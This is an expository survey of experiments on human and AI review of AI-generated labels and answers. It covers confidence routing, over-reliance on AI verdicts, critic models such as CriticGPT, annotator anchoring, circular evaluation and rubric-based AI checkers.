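Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI is right 87.7% of the time, so it has about seven times as many right labels as wrong ones. A reviewer who overturns labels therefore improves accuracy only if the percentage of wrong labels she overturns is more than 7 times the percentage of right ones. On the 280 doubtful sentences, that ratio only has to be above about 1.5. In a later wave, people without help overturned 61.5% of the AI's wrong labels on the doubtful sentences and 28.7% of the right ones, a ratio of 2.1. This is enough for the doubtful sentences but far too low for the full set. The condition is less strict for a reviewer who only discards items, because discarding a right item wastes it but doesn't create an error.

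The AI made 236 errors, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences where routing kept its verdict. These make up roughly three quarters of the errors that remain at 91.3% accuracy. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

The gain may also be smaller on new data, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, though a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. As in the routing studies described earlier, the correct labels were human verdicts. The research team reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, so the final check in the experiment was the team's own judgement.

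### Why the AI's verdicts misled people

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI checker's output people should see. They split raters into ten separate groups. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the output, and one saw two opposing AI arguments for each sentence. The table shows how often individual raters in three of these groups judged the 280 doubtful sentences correctly. The 45% figure follows from the other numbers in its row.

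| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotes | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The AI's full output raised people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on sentences where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was right on only six in ten sentences. The quotes helped less when the AI was right but did not lower accuracy when it was wrong. They were the only kind of help that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

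On the sentences the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell significantly when they saw its verdict with a confidence score or with reasoning, but not when they saw the verdict alone. People who see the AI's reasoning have to find the flaw in a finished argument, while people who see only quotes have to work out for themselves what the quotes imply. Jain and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that the AI's reasoning is more likely to be wrong on the sentences that routing sends to people.

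The effect of confidence scores is more surprising, because every score on these sentences was 62% or lower and the raters knew that they could read a score as the likelihood that the AI was right. One possible reason for the effect is that even a score of 58% means the AI is more likely right than wrong, so agreeing looks sensible to a rater who is unsure. But raters who worked alone were right 67% of the time, so raters would have done better to trust their own judgment.

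The group that saw opposing arguments did not over-rely on the AI, but was right only 65% of the time. Its members had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it. Every kind of help also made people slower.

In some groups, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people without AI help, accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong was 67% with the bonus and 61% without it, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them with or without the bonus.

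A significant result for one of nine kinds of help is weak evidence on its own. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, at least one result as strong as the one for quotes would occur by chance about one time in five. But other experiments point the same way. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI answers against source documents. Explanations written by a language model made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones, while passages retrieved from the document were a good compromise between speed and accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people judged 122 items on which an AI system had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, and people adopted the AI's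 wrong answer more than half the time.

### What changed with practice

The benefit of the quotes disappeared when the raters had more experience. Jain and colleagues ran a third wave with the same pool of people, who had by then practised on this task and on fact-checking tasks for other teams. Without help, individual accuracy on all sentences rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third, and accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%.

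These more practised raters did no better with the AI's quotes than without them. When they saw everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, their accuracy on the doubtful sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. A likely explanation is that practised people could find good evidence themselves, so the quotes added little, while the verdicts still swayed them even though the checker was right only 60.5% of the time. Following such a checker lowers accuracy more for skilled raters than for less skilled ones.

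Practice may also account for much of the apparent benefit of the AI's evidence. The 91.3% figure came from a run open to everyone who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% it improves on came from the first wave, when the raters were new. In the third wave, which compared equally experienced people, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes.

The third wave is probably the better guide for a company whose staff check data for months. If the company tests its reviewing screen on newcomers, it could choose a kind of help that later makes the same people worse at checking. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting both the routing threshold and the form of help, and they see reasons beyond accuracy for keeping people involved.

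### Critic models

OpenAI had earlier tried a different kind of help, in which a model points out specific faults in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. This works if it is easier to confirm a fault than to find one. In Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a model summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote criticisms of summaries. Labellers then listed every flaw they could find.

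Labellers who saw up to eight of a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who saw none, and took little extra time. The share of the model's own summaries in which labellers found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating they gave those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

More criticisms don't necessarily mean better checking, because the labellers might have accepted wrong ones from the model. Saunders and colleagues tested this with summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The people who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the criticisms made without help to be valid, and 71% of those made with it. So the help did lead labellers to real errors, but they still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

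Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the faulty code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

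The inserted bugs gave the contractors something to check the critiques against. Without a known bug, the contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on code without known bugs did much worse. Inserting bugs is a way to use known-answer items in training, so it has the limitation discussed in the theory, that people can plant only errors they can think of. McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than the model's own errors that raters had caught.

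CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

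The critics also flagged nonexistent bugs and trivial issues much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. A search procedure let the researchers choose the length of critiques, but it didn't determine which length was best.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often kept or deleted comments but rarely added any. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people alone. Reviewers who work this way may catch few of the errors that the model misses.

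The researchers also ran a CriticGPT model on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When the model reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the critique pointed to a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second person found such a problem in 6% of the answers rated flawless.

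The critique helped each reviewer less than the gap between 24% and 6% suggests, because the critic had already picked out the answers it objected to, and these probably contained more errors than the average answer rated flawless. Reading the critique first may also have made some reviewers agree with it too easily. Even so, the test found hundreds of errors in real training data that a human reviewer had approved. Most of these tasks did not involve code, although the critic had been trained on code.

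### When people talk to the AI first

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported a more hopeful result from Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researchers gave people questions on subjects where they expected the AI to know more than the average person but less than an expert. People could ask a chatbot anything they liked before choosing one of four answers. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other asked about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story.

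On the exam questions, people alone were right 57% of the time, the AI alone 66% at best, and people with the chatbot 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Participants said they learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its long chains of reasoning. They asked about each answer option in a separate conversation and requested quotes from the story that they could look up.

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants on each task after the researchers removed the best performer from each group. The two people removed had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the AI, so they didn't fit a design meant for people who know less than the system they oversee. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which supervisors in a real chain can't do. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest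 possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, people who chose the right answer had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who chose the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. A second set of transcripts, made with a stronger model, showed the same pattern. These results don't fit well with the idea that people succeeded by questioning the AI closely.

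Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and followed the AI on the rest. This strategy can do better than either the person or the AI alone, even if the person never checks the AI's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others, so she gets 55% right. If, instead of guessing, she follows an AI that is right 65% of the time, she gets 79% right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she gets 97% right, only two points more than the AI alone.

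The transcripts can't show whether longer conversations caused the wrong answers, because hard questions may lead to both. For the stories, where few participants could have known the answer beforehand, longer conversations weren't associated with more wrong answers. The gain there may have come from checking quotes against the text.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that most people can't answer from their own knowledge, covering contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who always accepted them would score 75%.

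The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% after the conversation, which was significantly worse than the AI by itself. Another group first read the AI's arguments for both answers and reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the AI's score. These arguments helped where the AI was wrong, but not overall. The chance of a £6 bonus made no difference.

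The longer version also describes 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the AI had originally given a wrong one. In 20 of them, the AI had changed its answer by the time it talked to the participant. In 40, the person found contradictions in what the AI said, combined pieces of information from it, or both. So some people checked the AI successfully, but not often enough to make up for the right answers that participants rejected.

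The main experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer.

People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups together spent roughly 1,700 hours on research, but neither beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. According to the formula from the routing experiment, to beat an AI that is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who chooses between two answers must overturn more than three times as large a share of the wrong ones as of the right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the share must be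 more than 19 times as large.

Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. When they found nothing that contradicted the AI, many participants took that as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. The list of suggested research questions may not have helped because experts judged that only 39% of them were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

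Both experiments used models from 2023, and current models are far more capable. They might suggest better research questions, but if their answers are also right more often, a reviewer has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve on them. Recchia and colleagues tested simple kinds of help on laypeople, and note that experts or longer debates between AI systems could give better results.

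### When teams beat their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. The experiments measured different things, so the paper expresses every difference in standard deviations to make the results comparable. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The result depended mainly on which of the two was better alone. The team beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

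One study in the collection used the same setup for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people with AI were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%). When identifying birds, people with AI were right 90% of the time, better than both people alone (81%) and the AI alone (73%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

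Checking AI answers often means choosing between fixed options, and human-AI teams in these experiments performed worse when they did that. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much like a reviewer at the end of a data chain. Routing picks out the items on which people are better than the AI, even if they are worse overall, which is why Jain and colleagues got a gain from combining people and AI.

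*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.35). Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. They also improved more over people alone when the AI gave explanations, perhaps because explanations lead people to follow an AI that is usually right. But these comparisons are exploratory, and only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone.

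*AutoAnalysis* also relied on AI systems to find the papers and extract the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each step, and a model from a different company checked another 30. They call their own audit a sanity check and warn that models from different families may make similar errors.

### The missing training step

All these experiments count correct labels, correct answers or flaws found. None trained a model on the labels that people produced with AI help, so they can't show whether better checking leads to a better model. McAleese and colleagues write that they wanted to train one model on ratings made with a critic and another on ratings made without it, but this was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would improve the trained model.

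They also said the assumption might fail because a critic can remove some human biases from the labels while adding biases of its own, and consistent errors may do more damage in training than scattered ones. Suppose two datasets each have 9% of their labels wrong. In one, the errors are spread at random over all subjects. In the other, most of them concern medicines, because the AI checker is confidently wrong about dosages. The datasets are equally accurate, but only the second would consistently teach a model the wrong doses.

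This matters for the routing result, where the AI had made about three quarters of the remaining errors with high confidence. The experiment doesn't show whether these errors have a pattern that a model could learn. The work on CriticGPT also doesn't show whether a missed bug is worse for training than an invented one. To find out, McAleese and colleagues would have had to collect a separate dataset for each balance of missed and invented bugs and train a model on it.

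The experiments also needed correct answers to measure anything, so they used questions that people had already settled. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI improves, and suspect there may already be no good way to get them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

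## Experiments on people reviewing AI labels in matters of judgement

Researchers can count how often people are right when they check calculations or factual claims. Many labels in training data, however, are judgements about whether a text is, for example, sad, offensive, sceptical or helpful, and careful readers can disagree about these without anyone making a mistake. If a model suggests a label, a reviewer may accept it because she can defend it, even though she would have chosen a different one herself.

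Suppose a company has 100 customer complaints that one could fairly call either "disappointed" or "angry". Reviewers working alone would label 30 of them angry, while a model suggests "angry" for 70. If the reviewers accept the suggestion 80% of the time and otherwise choose as they would alone, they label about 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 complaints as angry. That is about twice as many as without the model, but an audit that checked labels one at a time would miss the shift, because each label is defensible and only the totals show the change.

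### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this shift in a preregistered experiment, fixing their hypotheses before collecting the data. They hired 410 people online, who made over 7,000 annotations on excerpts from two sets of group conversations, 200 from each. In one set, New Yorkers talked about the pandemic and their vaccine decisions, and community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the themes. In the other, people in Boston discussed problems in their communities before the 2021 mayoral election, and there were 41 labels.

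Some excerpts leave a lot of room for interpretation. In one, a New York speaker praises a place called Phipps, where there are activities for children and people get jobs. The model suggested the label for employers as an influence on health decisions. A reader could also argue for the label on civic organisations, the one on useful resources, or no label at all, since the excerpt doesn't mention health.

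Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw only the text. Three other groups also saw labels from GPT-4, one as a list below the text, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as highlighted options in the answer form. The researchers ran all three versions on the New York excerpts. They then repeated the plain-list version with an open model, Llama 3.1, and on the Boston excerpts.

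In the control group, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested for the New York excerpts. When people saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the version. If these include the 40% that people would have chosen anyway, the majority adopted 68% to 78% of the rest. The figure for Llama's suggestions was 65%. Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew that an AI had made them.

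Majority voting probably magnified the effect. Suppose each annotator chooses a suggested label independently and with the same probability. If the suggestion raises that probability from 45% to 70%, the chance that at least three of five choose the label rises from 41% to 84%. Suggestions also make the annotators look more reliable. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the form highlighted those labels.

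The mix of labels changed as well. The majority used the label "basing decisions on data" for 4 of the 200 excerpts without help and for 19 with the plain list. An analyst would conclude from the first result that data rarely influenced these speakers' vaccine decisions, and from the second that it was one of their more common motives. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4 used the label only 12 times, so the annotators may have picked it up from the suggestions and then applied it to other excerpts.

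The suggestions did not save time. On the New York excerpts, people took an average of 54 seconds without help, 66 seconds with the highlighted labels, 78 or 79 with GPT-4's lists and 91 with Llama's. But the aided groups also had to rate the suggestions for every excerpt, so the extra time may come from the rating.

People who had seen the model's suggestions for the New York excerpts felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. They failed the test questions mixed into the task about as often as the control group, so their understanding had apparently stayed the same. But the researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so the results could not show whether people's choices on contested excerpts had moved toward the model's.

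### How the suggestions become the standard

Many projects use human labels to measure how good a model is, often with the F1 score. If a label appears *a* times in the model's output and *b* times in the human standard, and *m* of these match, the score is 2m/(a + b). It is 1 when the two sets of labels are identical and 0 when none match.

Suppose a model gives a label to 20 excerpts, and people working alone also give it to 20, but only 8 excerpts are in both sets. The model scores 16/40, or 0.40. If the project instead shows people the model's labels before they decide, they accept 17 of the 20, including the 8 they would have chosen anyway, and also choose 5 of the 12 others they would have chosen alone. The project treats the resulting 22 labels as the human standard, so the model's same 20 labels now score 34/42, or 0.81.

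This can also lead the project to pick the wrong model. A rival model that labels exactly as the unaided people did would score 1 against their original labels. Against the new standard, it would match 13 times and score 26/42, or 0.62, well behind the first model.

In the experiment, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when measured against the majority labels of people working without AI suggestions. Each scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its own suggestions. For one label, on trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Schroeder and colleagues point out that nobody recommends testing a model on labels it has influenced, but they expect such testing to become more common as people approve model output in more systems. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls the general problem circularity and suggests measuring it by also ranking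 systems with human evaluation and checking how far the rankings differ.

It can be hard to notice when the standard used to judge labels is circular. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked crimes, accidents and disasters. Three people annotated each video with a model's suggestions and three without. The annotators who saw the suggestions agreed more with one another, scoring 0.67 against 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

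To test whether the suggestions had distorted the labels, the researchers compared both groups with the majority view of all six annotators. The aided group scored 0.64 and the unaided group 0.63, and the researchers concluded that the suggestions had not distorted people's judgement. But half of the six annotators had seen the suggestions, and because they agreed with one another more than the unaided annotators did, they probably had more than half of the influence on the majority view. It would have been fairer to compare both groups with a separate group of unaided annotators.

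### When the pull is weaker or useful

Moving toward the model's labels can also be an improvement. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), trained assessors decided whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. They matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw it. The two groups of judgements covered different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole increase.

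Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch, matching GPT-4o in just over half of them and the original assessor in about a third. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, which a suggestion might have helped them find. But much of the dispute was about the boundaries between full, partial and no support. On these items, the new judge most often chose full support, the original assessors no support, and GPT-4o partial support.

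People also resist plainly poor suggestions. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five trained annotators reviewed a model's labels for sentences from Brazilian television news. Each label named the kind of scene a word evokes, such as buying or moving, from a list of 1,429. The annotators accepted only 6.6% of the labels unchanged, deleted about 20% and corrected most of the rest.

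The number of different scenes per news story rose from about 68 without the model to 81 with it. This may not contradict Schroeder and colleagues' result, because annotators also covered more sentences per story when they had the model's labels, and the number of scenes per sentence hardly changed. The corrected labels were still closer to the model's than unaided labels were, with a similarity of 0.78 against 0.63, so even these annotators may have moved toward the model. Attitude may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer of its errors.

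### Judging first

One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own label before she sees the AI's. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) gives some support for this order. In a preregistered study, people estimated a number and saw a suggested figure, the anchor, either before or after the background information. The study scored each estimate by dividing its distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor, so an estimate equal to the anchor scores 0 and a correct one scores 1. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came later. Reading the background information first weakened the anchor's influence but probably did not remove it. AI checkers may have a similar weakness. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests this by showing them a random earlier score.

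Experts who have already made their own estimate can still follow the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task on which experts often differ. Two weeks later, the same experts estimated again with an AI's estimate shown to them. The second estimates were more accurate overall, and the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight in them as the expert's own first estimate.

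A weight of 0.45, for example, means that an expert who first estimates 20% and then sees the AI's estimate of 40% will move 45% of the way towards it, to 29%. This can matter because one common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of that threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. The AI had more influence under time pressure, and less on experienced experts.

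Some of this weight may not be anchoring. The AI's figure and an expert's second estimate both depend on the real percentage, so they would be related even if the expert ignored the AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the weight this explains.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which accountants must record a conclusion, their evidence and their confidence before the AI's panel opens. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or makes people stick to their own first mistakes. Either way, a project that keeps the first labels can measure how much people changed them after seeing the panel, and can test the model against labels it did not influence. However, people have to label every item in full, so the AI can't save them that work.

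### Labelling without the AI

In blind double labelling, two people label the same items separately, without seeing the AI's labels. The table shows how much time people needed with and without suggestions in four studies.

| Study and task | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues, New York excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 91 seconds |
| Schroeder and colleagues, Boston excerpt | 72 seconds | 84 seconds |
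| Gutiérrez and colleagues, video | 190 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Belcavello and colleagues, sentence | 15.0 minutes | 13.0 minutes |
| Langner and colleagues, emotions in a text | about 50% longer | – |

The averages hide a lot of variation. Belcavello and colleagues' annotators were slower with suggestions on 7 of the 12 news stories.

The last row comes from a study that produced training data, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025). The team had DeepSeek-V3 label 10,000 Polish texts for 24 emotions and impressions, then trained smaller models on the labelled texts. Two annotators checked 40 texts while seeing the model's labels, and agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing them, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels for another 160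 texts.

The small drop in agreement is only weak evidence that the model's labels didn't sway the annotators, because the test was small and a stable agreement rate can hide a change in the mix of labels. The final figures show slightly more agreement between each annotator and the model (0.82 and 0.80) than between the two annotators (0.79), as one would expect if both started from the model's labels and changed different ones. Most of the human checking of this training data was done by people who had already seen the model's labels.

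A project could label only a sample blind. If blind labelling takes 50% longer, doing it for one item in ten adds 5% to the total time. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, 200 excerpts with five annotators each were enough to show that a label had become nearly five times as common.

### Refining the instructions

People can also improve the labelling instructions instead of correcting individual labels. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, did this at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators infer from a sentence whether the speaker is, say, an adult or a vegetarian. GPT-4o described patterns in existing labels, and language experts turned the useful ones into rules. For instance, they decided that calling a restaurant vegetarian is not evidence of the speaker's diet. Annotators then relabelled about 3,000 sentences in 11 languages under the new rules,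 without seeing the model's labels first.

The new instructions changed the labels substantially in some languages. Agreement between old and new labels for the speaker's gender was above 0.9 on the kappa scale in Japanese and Italian, but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The sample deliberately contained many disputed sentences, so these figures overstate the change in the whole collection. Gao and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary review, so the study doesn't show how much anchoring it prevented.

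The model could still influence the result through the patterns it described and through the final check. In that check, a senior expert reviewed a random sample and some of the sentences on which the model and the annotator disagreed. Every label was a yes or a no, so overruling the annotator in a disagreement always meant adopting the model's label. The expert did so only when there was clear evidence against the annotator's label.

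*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's agreement with experts improves when its instructions are rewritten. Two experts separately labelled messages people had sent to AI companions, answering four questions about how much the writers revealed about themselves. A program compared the model's labels with one expert's and rewrote the instructions to reduce the differences. On messages held back for testing, the model's average agreement with the first expert rose from 58.5% to 71.5%, and with the second from 56.1% to 63.5%. Each expert first had to label at least 124 messages per question. CALICO also lets experts revise instructions by commenting on the model's mistakes, but the experiment did not test this with users.

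The two experts agreed on how intimate a message was only 34.8% of the time. When the model used instructions that the program had fitted to the first expert, its labels matched hers on 75.2% of the test messages and the second expert's on 41.0%. With instructions fitted to the second expert, its labels matched his on 71.4% and the first expert's on 51.4%. The test had only 35 messages, but the gaps are large. Better instructions made the model follow a particular person's judgement more closely, but the company still has to decide whose judgement the model should follow.

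## Experiments on AI systems that check other AI systems

Once people have agreed on the labelling instructions, they can have AI check individual items while they manage the AI checkers. A manager writes or revises the rubric, chooses the model that applies it, tests that model on items whose correct verdict she knows, and decides cases the rubric doesn't cover. She would see the faulty solution to the coat problem only if it came up in a test or as an exception. The quality of the data depends on the AI checker and on whether her tests reveal its weaknesses.

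### Revising a rubric once

Writing rubrics by hand is expensive. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* gives the example of HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Models can write criteria cheaply, but the survey cites evidence that poor rubrics mislead reward models and make grading less accurate.

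The survey credits Shi and colleagues (2025) with a compromise in which a model drafts the rubric, experts revise it once, and AI checkers apply the revised version to all the answers. People who graded with a shared rubric also agreed with each other more.

For the coat problem, the draft might contain the criterion "every step follows from what came before". An expert tries it on a few solutions and sees that the AI checker accepts "4% of 96 is about 4" as harmless rounding. She adds a rule that a solution may round only its final answer. Without the early rounding, the faulty method gives 99.84 euros instead of 100, so the mistake shows in the answer. The checker then applies her rule to 10,000 problems that she doesn't have to read.

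A mistake in the rubric also affects every solution it applies to. Suppose the rubric tells the checker to reject any solution that rounds before the final step. If 300 of the 10,000 problems ask how many buses a school needs, and a correct solution has to round up halfway through, the checker will reject all 300 correct solutions. A human reviewer who occasionally misjudges an item makes scattered errors, but a bad line in a rubric causes the same error on every problem of that kind.

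The expert can also revise the rubric only for the cases she has seen, so other methods in the survey keep revising it. Harada and colleagues (2025) compared an AI checker's grades with human grades and rewrote the rubric where the two differed. Even when the first draft was minimal, the final rubric was about as good as one written by hand. But people still have to grade a sample of answers for the comparison.

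### Self-checks and checks by another model

A manager must also decide whether the model that drafted a label may check it. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Annotation Orchestration* that, on average, having the same model check its own labels worked better than using a different model, even though a different model would seem the better choice if independence between checkers is valuable.

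One experiment used 1,881 messages that tutors had written in 30 online maths sessions. GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave every message one of eleven labels for what the tutor was doing, such as giving praise, giving a hint or asking the student to explain a step, along with a short reason. In a self-check, each model compared its own label with the rubric and kept or changed it. In a cross-check, one of the other models did this after seeing the first model's label and reason.

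The average kappa between the models' labels and the reference labels was 0.32 with no check, 0.44 after a cross-check and 0.64 after a self-check. Self-checks helped most with labels that depend on the tutor's intention, such as asking a student to explain.

A model with a fixed blind spot would have confirmed its own mistakes, so many of the first labels were probably wrong for a more ordinary reason. The models had labelled long stretches of conversation, typically about 80 turns, and may have applied the rubric carelessly, which a second look at each label could correct. A different model also interprets the rubric in its own way, and if it is stricter, it may overturn correct labels.

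The results of cross-checking varied a lot by pair. Gemini often improved Claude's labels, while GPT sometimes made Gemini's worse. The paper contradicts itself about Claude checking GPT, with one passage reporting lower agreement and another listing the pair among the consistent improvements. A project therefore has to test whether a second model helps with the specific labeler and checker it plans to use.

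The reference labels are a weakness of the study. One researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test, each labelled all the messages. Where they disagreed, on 501 messages, a second person chose between the two labels without knowing which came from the model, and preferred Gemini's 53% of the time. About 88% of the reference labels therefore match Gemini's. Nobody rechecked the other 1,380 messages, so any mistake the researcher and Gemini shared remained in the reference labels.

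Ahtisham and colleagues see no evidence of bias, because Gemini without a check did not do much better than the other models. But with checks, Gemini had the highest average agreement, 0.77 compared with 0.73 for GPT. This may be due to Gemini's skill or to its part in making the standard, and the study provides no way to determine which.

### Planted flaws

Known-answer items can test AI checkers as well as human ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, science, law, programming and Lojban. Experts marked each solution as correct or flawed, and for most of the flawed ones the collection also gives the location or a description of the error. The researchers asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 whether a solution was flawed and what was wrong with it.

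The second answer shows whether a checker rejects a solution for the right reason. The table gives the share of flawed items on which the best model named the same error as the reference, and the same share for a human expert or group of experts.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about US law | 82% | 59% |
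| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The best model in each row matched or clearly beat the human experts on everything except surgery, where the difference was small. The medical comparison probably favors the models, because the human figure comes from a single clinician, while several clinicians helped set the reference. The researchers also picked the best of eight models for each row after seeing the results, whereas a manager has to choose a checker before knowing how well it will do on her data.

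The last row resembles the coat problem, in which a correct conclusion rests on a faulty step. The best model found the fault in only 40% of these arguments, and the people did worse. Recchia and colleagues concluded from the failures that errors are easier to find when the final answer is also wrong. They add that the experts agreed poorly on these items, so some items may not have a single right answer.

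On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o separated correct from flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4, but identified the error less often. A manager who counts only correct acceptances and rejections would rate the two about equally. If the drafting model then uses the checker's comments to correct its work, GPT-4o's comments would more often point it to the wrong step. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier to catch such comments.

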